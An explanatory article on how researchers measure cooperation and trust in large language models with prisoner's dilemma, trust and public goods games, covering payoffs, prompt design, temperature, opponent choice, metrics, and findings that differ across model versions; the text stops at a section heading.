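# Measuring trust and cooperation across successive versions of AI models

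## Trust and cooperation games, and what a model version is

Trust and cooperation games are short decision problems that experimental economists use to measure how people treat one another when money is at stake. In each game, players could earn more together, but a player who cooperates gives up money they could have earned by acting alone. Researchers have run these games with people since the 1950s. In the 2020s they began running them with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because companies now let these models shop and negotiate for their customers. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best known of the games, the cooperation rate (the share of decisions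 in which a player cooperates) ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent across the models. Whether a given rate is high or low depends on the rules, what a purely selfish player would do, and what people do.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither knows the other's choice. In Affonso's standard version, they receive the following points, with the first player's listed first.

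| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the game lasts a single round and the first player cares only about points. If the second player cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the second player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, which makes it a dominant strategy. The second player faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both earn 1 point, though each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

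Other payoffs also work if they meet two conditions, which Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) use in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the payoff for mutual defection (1), and S is what a lone cooperator gets (0). The first condition, T > R > P > S, makes defection dominant. The second, 2R > T + S, means that two cooperators earn more between them (6) than a defector and a cooperator do (5). Without it, two players could do better over many rounds by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

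The exact payoffs affect how people play, although they make no difference to a purely selfish player in a single round as long as the first condition holds. Gächter and colleagues varied the payoffs in three experiments with 1,993 participants and found that cooperation rose with the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, (R − P)/R, which is two thirds in the table above. The risk of cooperating alone, (P − S)/P, had no reliable effect. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) had pooled 96 earlier studies and concluded that risk best explains cooperation in one-round games. But Mengel's data included games that break the two conditions, and the effect of risk disappeared when Gächter and colleagues excluded those games. A cooperation rate therefore applies only to a particular payoff table, and two studies with different tables could correctly report different rates for the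 same model.

### Repetition and the last round

Most of Affonso's games last ten rounds against the same opponent. Two players who cooperate throughout earn 30 points each, and two who defect throughout earn 10 each. Affonso's prompt includes the total number of rounds, so backward induction leads two selfish players to defect in every round, even though each could punish the other's defection one round later. In round ten, no later round remains for punishment, so both defect, as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this in round nine, and nothing they do then will change round ten, so they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

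People do not play that way. Affonso puts human cooperation in the final round at 10 to 20 per cent, after a decline from higher rates earlier on. One explanation is that players are selfish but uncertain about each other. *Gender Differences in Cooperation* describes a player who believes there is a small chance of facing a genuine altruist. That player can benefit from posing as an altruist for a while to build a reputation, until cooperation breaks down near the end. Early cooperation is thus compatible with pure self-interest. Cooperation in the last round is harder to explain that way, so researchers look separately at the endgame effect, the change in the cooperation rate between the second-last round and the last.

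An uncertain end changes the reasoning itself. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ. The players never know that a round is the last, so backward induction has nowhere to start. Now take an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and defects for ever after, a rule that game theorists call grim trigger. Steady cooperation against this opponent earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. Immediate defection earns 5 points once and 1 point in each later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when

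3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

If the game has a three-in-four chance of continuing, cooperation is worth 12 points and defection 8. If the chance is one in four, cooperation is worth 4 points and defection about 5.3. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium even when the chance is high, so cooperation is possible in theory but not predicted. *Facing the Grim Truth*, a study of people playing against programmed opponents, notes that a significant proportion of subjects always defect even when the chance of continuing is high enough to support cooperation.

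### The trust game

Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma both takes a risk on the other player and treats that player well. The trust game separates the two by having the players move in turn. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced it in 1995 as the investment game, and EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives their rules and results. Both players start with $10. The sender moves first and passes any part of this money to an anonymous receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver then chooses how much to return. If the sender passes x and the receiver returns y, the sender ends with 10 − x + y dollars and the receiver with 10 + 3x − y.

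Suppose the sender passes $5. The receiver gets $15 on top of the original $10 and so has $25. If the receiver returns $7, the sender finishes with $12 and the receiver with $18, so both gain. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with $5 and the receiver with $25. A selfish receiver always returns nothing. A sender who foresees this passes nothing, and both finish with $10, although passing the full $10 would have raised their combined money from $20 to $40.

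The amount sent measures trust, and the amount returned measures trustworthiness. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models from OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek play the sender for ten rounds against a simple program that always returned 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Because the models played only the sender, the experiment measured only trust. Li and colleagues point out that when the number of rounds is known, sending $0 is the only equilibrium, by the same backward induction as before, while an uncertain end allows equilibria with trust. In earlier experiments with GPT models, they tried both conditions and saw no significant difference in the amounts sent, which suggests that those models were not reasoning back from the last round.

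In the original experiment, 30 of 32 senders sent money, and the average amount sent was $5.16. The average amount returned was $4.66, so senders lost slightly on average. Of the 28 receivers whose partner had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, while another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

Return figures need care because authors divide by different amounts. The $4.66 returned in the 1995 experiment is about 90 per cent of what the senders passed, but 30 per cent of the tripled money the receivers got. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* divides by the amount sent, so it gives the higher figure for that experiment. A sender breaks even when the receiver returns one third of the tripled money.

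In AI research, "trustworthiness" can also mean whether people can rely on a model. Benchmarks of this kind score properties such as whether the model's answers are true and free of bias. They do not measure how much money it would send or return to a partner. Li and colleagues similarly list metrics of bias, safety and alignment among the existing tests, and treat trusting behaviour as something those tests leave out. A model could answer every factual question correctly, including why sending $0 is the equilibrium, and still send $0.

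### The public goods game

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In the version used in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, four players receive 40 pence each and choose how much to put into a common project. Every penny in the project pays half a penny to each of the four, including those who put in nothing. A contributor therefore gets back only half of each penny they put in, while the group receives two pence.

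If all four contribute everything, the project holds 160 pence and pays 80 to each player. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40. If three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the project holds 120 pence and pays 60 to each, so the three finish with 60 and the fourth with 100. A player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so in equilibrium nobody contributes. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the incentive to keep the money by changing the return on each penny contributed, and Affonso's set of games includes versions with high, medium and low returns.

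### How people play

Meta-analyses, which pool many separate experiments, supply the human averages against which researchers usually set the models.

| Measure | Selfish prediction | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma | 0 | about 37 per cent |
| Amount sent in the trust game | 0 | about 50 per cent of the starting money |
| Amount returned in the trust game | 0 | about 37 per cent of the tripled sum |
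| Contribution to a public good | 0 | about 38 per cent of the starting money |

Affonso cites all four. The figure for the amount sent comes from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which pooled 162 replications of the Berg game with more than 23,000 participants. More recent results are similar. In *The determinants of trust*, which covers large representative samples in six rich countries, senders passed 6 units out of 10 on average and receivers returned 34 per cent. At a return of 37 per cent, each dollar sent brings back $1.11, so senders gain slightly on average.

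These human averages are only a rough benchmark for models. The prisoner's dilemma figure comes from one-round games, whereas most of the models' games last ten rounds, and repetition gives even selfish players reasons to cooperate early. Johnson and Mislin found that the amount people send depends significantly on whether their partner is simulated, and models often play against simple programs. Averages also hide how much people vary. In the six-country study, 40 per cent of senders passed exactly half their money, 28 per cent passed all of it and 5 per cent passed none. A model that sends exactly half every time would come close to the human average without reproducing this variation. The averages are useful for judging whether a model's rate is unusual, but they do not establish which rate is correct.

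### Versions, families, tiers and reasoning modes

A model version is one released model that researchers can test separately, such as GPT-4.1 Mini or Claude Opus 4.6. A model family consists of the successive versions that one developer releases under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Developers usually offer several sizes at once, and a version's size tier is its place in that range, from small and cheap to large and expensive. Anthropic's cheap tier is Haiku, with Sonnet and Opus above it. OpenAI adds Mini or Nano to the names of its smaller models. Two versions from one family can differ in generation, tier or both. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano differ in both, so someone who compares only these two cannot tell whether generation or tier caused a difference in their results.

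Reasoning mode is a setting in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without this setting, and allowed models in reasoning mode up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with 4,096 for the others. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, have such reasoning built in. The setting matters here because backward induction is a chain of intermediate steps.

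An update can change how a model plays without changing how well it understands the game. This may be because developers train models in two stages. They first train a model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge, including the game theory in textbooks. They then train it towards the conduct they want, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. A developer can revise the second stage while the knowledge from the first stays much the same. The 25 models in Affonso's study differed little in games that call for coordination or strategic depth. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. But the models' cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48. Affonso attributes the similarity to shared training text and the difference to each developer's later training.

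That explanation is plausible, but Affonso accepts that the game data cannot establish it, because the study observed finished models and did not vary their training. Cheung and colleagues, whom Affonso cites, provide somewhat more direct evidence. They compared models before and after training on human feedback and found that this training amplified biases in moral choices, including a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action.

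Ordinary ability tests would probably miss a change of this kind, because they rely on an answer key and the prisoner's dilemma has none. Two models may both explain the payoffs perfectly, yet one may defect while the other cooperates. Li and colleagues worry that, because switching to a newer or cheaper model looks easy, companies that build on these models may switch on the strength of performance or price and overlook subtler changes in behaviour.

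## How a game is turned into a test for a language model

Because a language model takes in and produces text, researchers who test one on a prisoner's dilemma have to describe the game in words and turn the model's reply back into a move. They also have to choose an opponent and decide how to score the result. Each of these choices can raise or lower the cooperation rate. Affonso took the basic prompt format from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), and the example below follows it too.

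### The prompt

The prompt has three blocks: the rules, the history of earlier rounds and a request for a move. For round three of a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, it could read like this:

> Rules: You and another player will play 10 rounds. In each round you both pick J or F without seeing the other's pick. If you both pick J, you get 3 points each. If you both pick F, you get 1 point each. If your picks differ, the player who picked J gets 0 points and the player who picked F gets 5.
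>
> History: In round 1 you picked J and they picked J. You got 3 points and they got 3. In round 2 you picked J and they picked F. You got 0 points and they got 5.
>
> Request: This is round 3 of 10. Do you pick F or J?

Here J means cooperate and F means defect, but those words appear only in the researcher's records.

The model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so before each round the researcher's program adds the latest result to the history and sends the whole text again. The model can retaliate or forgive only on the basis of this history, and the researcher decides how long it is. A model that receives only the last round can copy its opponent's last move but cannot retaliate for a move made five rounds earlier. With no history, it cannot respond to its opponent at all. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested seven open models with between 0 and 80 past rounds and concluded that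 longer recall reduces cooperation. Akata and colleagues and Affonso both supply the full history.

Some prompts also give the model a goal. The prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tells the model to earn as many total points as possible over 100 rounds, and adds that the player is a human with a limited ability to compute optimal strategies. Akata and colleagues' basic prompt gives only the payoffs. A model that cooperates in the last round passes up points under either prompt, but it goes against an instruction only under the first.

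### Letters, order and the number of rounds

Researchers label the options with neutral letters because the words "cooperate" and "defect" can themselves influence the model's choice. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, cooperated in every round when the prompt used those words and in about half the rounds when it used "Circle" and "Square". Akata and colleagues used F and J. Affonso draws one of six letter pairs at random for each game, so that a bias towards a particular letter averages out.

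Affonso also shuffles the order in which the request lists the two options. This matters because some models choose mainly by position. Akata and colleagues left six smaller open models out of their main experiments because those models picked the first option more than 95 per cent of the time. If the cooperative option always came first, such a model would score above 95 per cent for cooperation. With random ordering it would score about 50 per cent, which could be mistaken for moderate cooperation. Shuffling removes the bias from the average, but researchers still have to check that the model's choices depend on something besides position.

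The rules block usually states the total number of rounds, which a player must know to use backward induction. A drop in cooperation in round ten can count as an endgame effect only if the prompt stated that round ten was the last.

### Temperature and the reply

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The temperature setting controls how randomly the program chooses among them. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1, it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. At other temperatures T above 0, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

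A model that gives the cooperative letter a probability of 60 per cent and the other letter 40 per cent will cooperate 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1, about 64 per cent at 0.7, and every time at 0. Affonso used a temperature of 1, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos 0.7, and Akata and colleagues 0, so the same model could have had a different cooperation rate in each study. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found such a difference when the small model Llama-3-8B played a version of the prisoner's dilemma that left out the game's name. It cooperated in every round when they always took its most probable answer, but in 51 per cent of rounds on average at 0.7, with large differences between runs. Another drawback of temperature 0 is that the same prompt should give the same answer each time, so repeating a game against a predictable opponent adds almost no information.

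The researcher's program then has to read the reply. Akata and colleagues asked for a single token and took whichever of the two letters the model gave the higher probability. This always produces a move, but the model can't reason in writing first. Affonso let the models write freely, searched the text for a valid letter, and discarded the game if there was none. This happened in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, so including the discarded games would change a cooperation rate by less than one percentage point, even if they had all gone the same way. A higher discard rate would be more worrying, especially if a model tended to give unreadable replies after its opponent had defected.

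### Three kinds of opponent

A fixed-strategy opponent is a short program that plays by a set rule. The simplest is always defect. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round one and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger defects for good after the other player's first defection. These rules have some basis in how people play. According to *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), a short list of strategies that includes all three covers more than 75 per cent of the samples in several experiments with people.

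Fixed strategies suit comparisons between versions because the opponent's rule can stay the same for years. If a new version cooperates less than the old one against the same tit-for-tat program, a change in the opponent's rule cannot be the reason. The two versions may still face different moves, though, because tit-for-tat answers each defection with one of its own, so a single early defection can change the rest of the game. A program that always defects makes the same moves against every version.

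A model can also exploit a program it plays against. If the program always cooperates, the model earns the most points by always defecting. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), researchers followed a model's written reasoning sentence by sentence without telling it what kind of program it faced. In one game against a program that always cooperated, the model became much more likely to defect once it had identified its opponent. A low cooperation rate against such a program may simply mean that the model worked out what it was playing against.

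In self-play, two copies of one model play each other. This shows whether the model can keep cooperating with a partner that behaves as it does. But if neither copy ever defects, the games don't show how the model responds to defection. A new version also changes both players at once, so researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model now starts fewer conflicts or recovers from them better.

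Cross-play pairs different models. It comes closest to a market in which agents from several companies deal with one another, but the result depends on both partners. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four open models play 50 rounds in every possible pairing. The three larger models cooperated in every round with their own copies and with one another, but when any of them played Llama-3-8B, which defected almost every time, both sides ended up defecting. Cross-play is also hard to repeat once developers retire the original models.

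The mix of opponents affects a player's score even if the player never changes. A player that follows tit-for-tat for ten rounds cooperates in every round against an opponent that always cooperates, but only in the first round against one that always defects. Its cooperation rate across the two games is 55 per cent. Adding a copy of the player to the pool of opponents raises the rate to 70 per cent.

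As a real example, the table shows the percentage of rounds in which each model cooperated in Akata and colleagues' ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against a program that defects only in round one | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| text-davinci-002 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
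| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

When each model plays against itself, GPT-4 looks identical to Llama 2 and text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. Against an opponent that always defects, GPT-4 stopped cooperating after one round, while the other two kept cooperating throughout. GPT-4 has no single cooperation rate, because its average depends on the opponent. It is 40 per cent against the three programs, 62.5 per cent against the four other models and 100 per cent against itself.

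The same caution applies to Affonso's 25 models. The sixteen in the main design, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, themselves and the programs, while the nine frontier models played only the programs. The study's highest and lowest cooperation rates therefore come from models that faced different sets of opponents. Tit-for-tat and three close variants also make up almost a third of the 13 prisoner's dilemma programs, so the programs are not a neutral sample. One remedy is to test every model against more than one kind of opponent. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two other models against both four programs and matched copies of themselves, with 30 runs per condition.

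### From moves to measures

Affonso reports the following measures, among others. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and the vertical bar means "given that the opponent has just played".

- Cooperation rate = rounds in which the model cooperated ÷ all rounds
- Reciprocation rate, P(C|C) = rounds in which the model cooperated right after the opponent cooperated ÷ all rounds right after the opponent cooperated
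- Forgiveness rate, P(C|D) = rounds in which the model cooperated right after the opponent defected ÷ all rounds right after the opponent defected
- Reciprocity index = P(C|C) − P(C|D)
- Endgame effect = cooperation rate in the last round − cooperation rate in the second-last round

In two invented games of ten rounds, the opponent is a program that follows a preset list of moves, so models A and B face the same moves in the same order.

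| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| Model A | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | C | C | D |
| Model B | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D |

Model A cooperated in seven of ten rounds, a rate of 70 per cent. The reciprocation rate depends on how A responded to the opponent's moves in rounds one to nine, since no round follows the tenth. The opponent cooperated in six of those rounds, and A cooperated in the next round five times, so P(C|C) is 5/6, or 83 per cent. The opponent defected in rounds three, five and six, and A cooperated next only after round six, so P(C|D) is 1/3, or 33 per cent. The reciprocity index is the difference, 50 percentage points. A cooperated in round nine and defected in round ten, which gives an endgame effect of −100 points. In a single game this effect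 can only be −100, 0 or 100, so researchers average it over many games.

Model B has the same cooperation rate but differs on every other measure.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 70% | 70% |
| P(C\|C) | 83% | 50% |
| P(C\|D) | 33% | 100% |
| Reciprocity index | +50 points | −50 points |
| Endgame effect | −100 points | 0 |

Model A mostly returns what it gets, and it defects once the opponent can no longer punish it. Model B cooperates for seven rounds and then defects for three, whatever the opponent does. Someone who saw only the scores, and not the sequence of moves, could easily misread B. Its index is negative because the opponent's defections happened to fall in the early rounds, while B was still cooperating, and not because B rewards defection. Its endgame effect is zero, even though B defected at the end, because B had already switched to defection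 in round eight.

*Nicer Than Humans* compares a model's whole sequence of moves with the moves a known strategy would have made against the same opponent. Tit-for-tat would have made the same move as model A in eight rounds out of ten and the same move as model B in four.

Another weakness of the conditional rates is that they account for only the previous round. Suppose the opponent defects in round one and cooperates from then on. Tit-for-tat defects in round two and then returns to cooperation, while grim trigger defects from round two to the end. Both have a forgiveness rate of zero, because only round two follows a defection and both defect in it. Their reciprocation rates differ, at 8/8 for tit-for-tat and 0/8 for grim trigger. Affonso labels a model a "grudge-holder" if its reciprocation rate is above 60 per cent and its forgiveness rate is below 3 per cent, and compares such models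 to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat, which holds no grudges, would usually meet the same definition. To tell the two apart, researchers need an opponent that defects and then returns to cooperation.

### What Akata and colleagues found

Akata and colleagues tested five models on 144 two-player games, each played for ten rounds, in which each player chooses between two options. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Each model's score was the points it earned as a share of the most it could have earned. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.85, and Llama 2 lowest, at 0.70. GPT-4 did better in games of the prisoner's dilemma type (0.87) than in games where the players need to agree on an option but prefer different ones (0.80). A high score does not imply cooperation, since defecting against a cooperator earns more than cooperating.

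They then looked more closely at one prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. The relative gain from mutual cooperation is (R − P)/R, where R is each player's payoff when both cooperate and P is the payoff when both defect. This is 3/8 here and 2/3 in Affonso's standard version, so the cooperation rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

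GPT-4 never cooperated again with the program that defected only in round one. Akata and colleagues call it "particularly unforgiving and selfish". "Unforgiving" fits the moves better than "selfish", because a selfish player who could reason backwards from round ten would also have defected on opponents that always cooperated, and GPT-4 did not. But a player that only wanted points would have made the same moves as one with a grudge, because the program cooperated from round two onwards whatever GPT-4 did. Defecting in those nine rounds earned 90 points, and cooperating would have earned 72.

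To find out what caused the result, Akata and colleagues shuffled the options, changed the letters, and replaced points with dollars or coins. Mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two of these combinations, both of which used coins. Cover stories, explicit goals and longer games also made no real difference. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned the most points. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating. In the first version of the study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), it did so in round three.

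The robustness checks make it unlikely that the result came from a quirk of one prompt. The sentence about mistakes, by contrast, gives the player a reason to treat a defection as an accident. People also forgive more readily when they know that others can make mistakes. GPT-4 could therefore forgive, but only when the prompt gave it a reason to. Akata and colleagues also report that it did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance that the game would continue, and they suggest that it may have lacked backward induction. If so, its perfect cooperation with itself may be due as much to a failure to look ahead as to goodwill.

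In another game, the Battle of the Sexes, both players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched a turn-taking program in only half the rounds. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it predicted the pattern correctly from round five. GPT-4 began to take turns once they required it to make a prediction before each choice.

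Finally, 195 people played both games against GPT-4 without knowing whether their opponent was a human or a machine. GPT-4 made a prediction before each move for only some of them. The predictions slightly increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but did not significantly change participants' scores. In the Battle of the Sexes, they improved both coordination and participants' scores.

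### A tournament with 240 strategies

Three programs cover only a few of the ways an opponent can behave. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, the Microsoft researchers Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used 240 established strategies, drawn from the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod began in 1980 and from later work. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some games had 50 rounds, and both players knew this in advance. Others had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round, so they lasted 20 rounds on average. The researchers repeated each pairing 20 times.

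They report that the models performed as well as the best classical strategies, and sometimes better. The models usually settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents and moved towards defection against hostile ones. Their wins and their lead in points grew as the games went on, though more slowly against strategies that adapted to them. Wins are a poor guide to cooperation, however, because a player who always defects can never finish behind its opponent, while tit-for-tat can never finish ahead. Tit-for-tat still won Axelrod's tournament, which counted total points, because it earned points steadily from mutual cooperation.

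The prompt also differs from the one Akata and colleagues used. Singh and colleagues named the game as an iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked the model to "cooperate" or "defect", so the models could draw on descriptions of the game and its famous strategies in their training data. They tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one with the most consistent results. This reduces noise, but the tournament cannot show how much the results depend on the wording.

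In a second experiment, the opponent changed its strategy in the middle of the game. According to the results table, models needed 3.7 rounds to adapt and people needed 5.4, but the introduction states that models adapted more slowly. The table also gives models a higher cooperation rate after the switch (about 67 per cent against 62), while the conclusion describes people's cooperation as more lasting. Only ten people took part, so the comparison would be weak even without these contradictions. The tournament is a better source because it used a range of opponents, which limits the effect of any one unusual program on the result. But Singh and colleagues do not name the models they tested, so nobody can run the same tournament on a later version and measure the change.

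## Trust games and other measures of trust across versions

*Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the trust game as a test for model agents. The researchers ran it with GPT-4, several older OpenAI models, and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each model played the sender, starting with $10, in the role of 53 invented characters with different ages, jobs and backgrounds. The model had to write down its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount, which let the researchers check whether the transfer followed from its reasoning.

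The models usually sent some money in the trust game. Most of the characters played by GPT-4 sent more than the human average of $5.97, while most of those played by one version of GPT-3.5-turbo sent less. The models also tended to trust human partners more than they trusted other models, so studies that describe the partner differently may find that the same version sends different amounts.

A sender in a trust game may also give money out of generosity. To separate generosity from trust, Xie and colleagues used a dictator game, in which the receiver still gets three times the transfer but cannot return any of it. In earlier experiments, people had sent $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game, so about 40 per cent of their transfer depended on the chance of a return. GPT-4 sent $6.9 and $6.3, a share of about 9 per cent. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity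 as people do. Both did send more when a return was possible, but GPT-4 sent nearly as much when it was not. If a later version sends less in the trust game, it may have become less generous while expecting just as much back.

### Six older models and three objectives

Li and colleagues tested four OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o3-mini) and two DeepSeek models (R1 and a smaller model based on Meta's Llama). All six were available by February 2025, so the findings cover older models. The GPT-3.5-turbo results come from an earlier round of experiments.

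Li and colleagues gave the model an objective in the ten-round games against programs that returned 0, 50 or 100 per cent of the tripled money. The first line of the prompt called it a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant. They divided the model's earnings by the most it could have earned if it had known the program's rule in advance.

To read these scores, it helps to work out what a sender earns by passing x dollars in one round.

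- If the program returns nothing, the sender earns 10 − x. The best choice is to send nothing, which earns $100 over ten rounds.
- If it returns half, the sender earns 10 − x + 1.5x, or 10 + 0.5x. The best choice is to send everything, which earns $150.
- If it returns everything, the sender earns 10 − x + 3x, or 10 + 2x. The best choice is again to send everything, which earns $300.

A sender that never sends anything finishes with $100 in all three cases, so it scores 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33. A sender that always sends the full $10 scores 0, 1.00 and 1.00. The table gives the actual scores for the profit-maximising prompt. Its last column converts the score with the fully generous partner into an average transfer per round, accurate to about 10 cents.

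| Model | Partner returns 0% | Partner returns 50% | Partner returns 100% | Average sent to the fully generous partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.65 | $4.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.70 | $5.50 |
| o1-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | $0 |
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | $1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 | $6.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 | $7.75 |

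o1-mini's scores exactly match those of a sender that never sends any money. It finished with about $100 of a possible $300 when its partner would have returned all the money. o1-mini and o3-mini seem to break from the pattern of the DeepSeek models and the two older GPT models, and Li and colleagues describe a "collapse" of trust in OpenAI's newer models.

### What collapsed

o3-mini behaved very differently with the "helpful" prompt. It scored 0.96 with the fully generous partner, so it earned about $288 and sent about $9.40 a round. With the partner that returned nothing, it scored 0.92, so it sent only about 80 cents a round. The same version could therefore tell a reliable partner from an unreliable one and adjust how much it sent.

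The "helpful" prompt reverses the trend seen across OpenAI's models in the profit-maximising condition. With the "helpful" prompt and a fully generous partner, GPT-3.5-turbo sent about $5.20 a round, GPT-4o-mini $6.10, o1-mini $6.85 and o3-mini $9.40. A researcher who ran only one of the two conditions would therefore report either that trust had risen with every new model or that it had collapsed, depending on the condition.

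The "risk-seeking" prompt produced the opposite problem, too much trust. o3-mini sent the full $10 in every round, even to the partner that never returned anything, and so scored 0.00 with that partner. o1-mini scored only 0.13, while DeepSeek-R1 cut its transfers and scored 0.57.

Under two of the three objectives, o1-mini and o3-mini lost the ability to adjust to their partner. They seem to have taken the assigned role to its extreme, whatever the partner did. This is a narrower finding than a general fall in trust, but it would still matter to a company that wanted an agent to make money. With the fully generous partner, o3-mini earned about $120 when prompted to maximize profit and more than twice as much when prompted to be helpful.

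Sending nothing is also the textbook answer if the receiver is selfish and everyone knows when the game ends. The scores compare each model with a sender that already knows the program's rule, which no real sender could know in advance. A fairer benchmark is a cautious sender that risks $1 in round one, sees what comes back, and then sends either nothing or everything. That sender would score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94 with the three partners. By this standard, o1-mini and o3-mini did very badly with the generous partner under the profit-maximising prompt, but the DeepSeek models also missed out on a lot of money.

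### How much the design explains

Li and colleagues cleared the conversation after every round and replaced it with a short summary of the number of rounds left, the average amount the model had sent and the average amount it had got back. The partner was a program that always returned the same share, so a model that had sent something could work out the partner's rule from the summary.

A model that had sent nothing could not tell from the summary how generous its partner was. The summary showed an average of $0 sent and $0 received, which would be true with any partner. Yet in one later round, o1-mini wrote that the history made it clear that transferring money brought no benefit, and it sent $0 again. o3-mini reasoned in much the same way. Sending $0 in round one could therefore lead a model to keep sending $0 for the rest of the game.

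The wording of the rules may have encouraged that first zero. The prompt described the receiver as a person "randomly matched" with the sender, whom the sender would not knowingly meet, and only later mentioned that the receiver stayed the same for all the rounds. If every partner is new, testing one tells the sender little about the next. In the published excerpts, DeepSeek-R1 is inconsistent about whether each round brings a new partner, and once it decides to send nothing for that reason. o3-mini refers to a "one-shot game" (the main text attributes this passage to o1-mini, but the appendix labels it o3-mini).

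Still, the design can't be the whole explanation, because all the models received the same rules and the same kind of summary, and the others did send money. o3-mini learned to trust the generous partner under the "helpful" prompt, and under the "risk-seeking" prompt it kept sending despite plenty of evidence that its partner returned nothing. Most likely, the profit-maximising instruction led o1-mini and o3-mini to send nothing in round one, which is the textbook answer, and the design then kept them doing so. Both models also have built-in reasoning, which the two GPT models lack, so the two pairs differ in more than generation.

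Li and colleagues varied the information given to o1-mini by removing the averages, the number of rounds left and the statement that the receiver stayed the same, one at a time. They saw no substantial change. But taking information away from a model that has learned nothing is a weak test. Adding information would be more useful, for instance by making the sender risk $1 in round one or by showing it how the receiver had treated other people.

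Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they used a limited set of prompts, all in English. For *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many descriptions of the trust game and six other economic tasks, varying the framing and style but not the payoffs. A simple statistical model fitted to a language model's choices under some descriptions was often poor at predicting its choices under another. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the other models they tested. Part of the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI could therefore be specific to the one description Li and colleagues used.

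### Asking models what they expect

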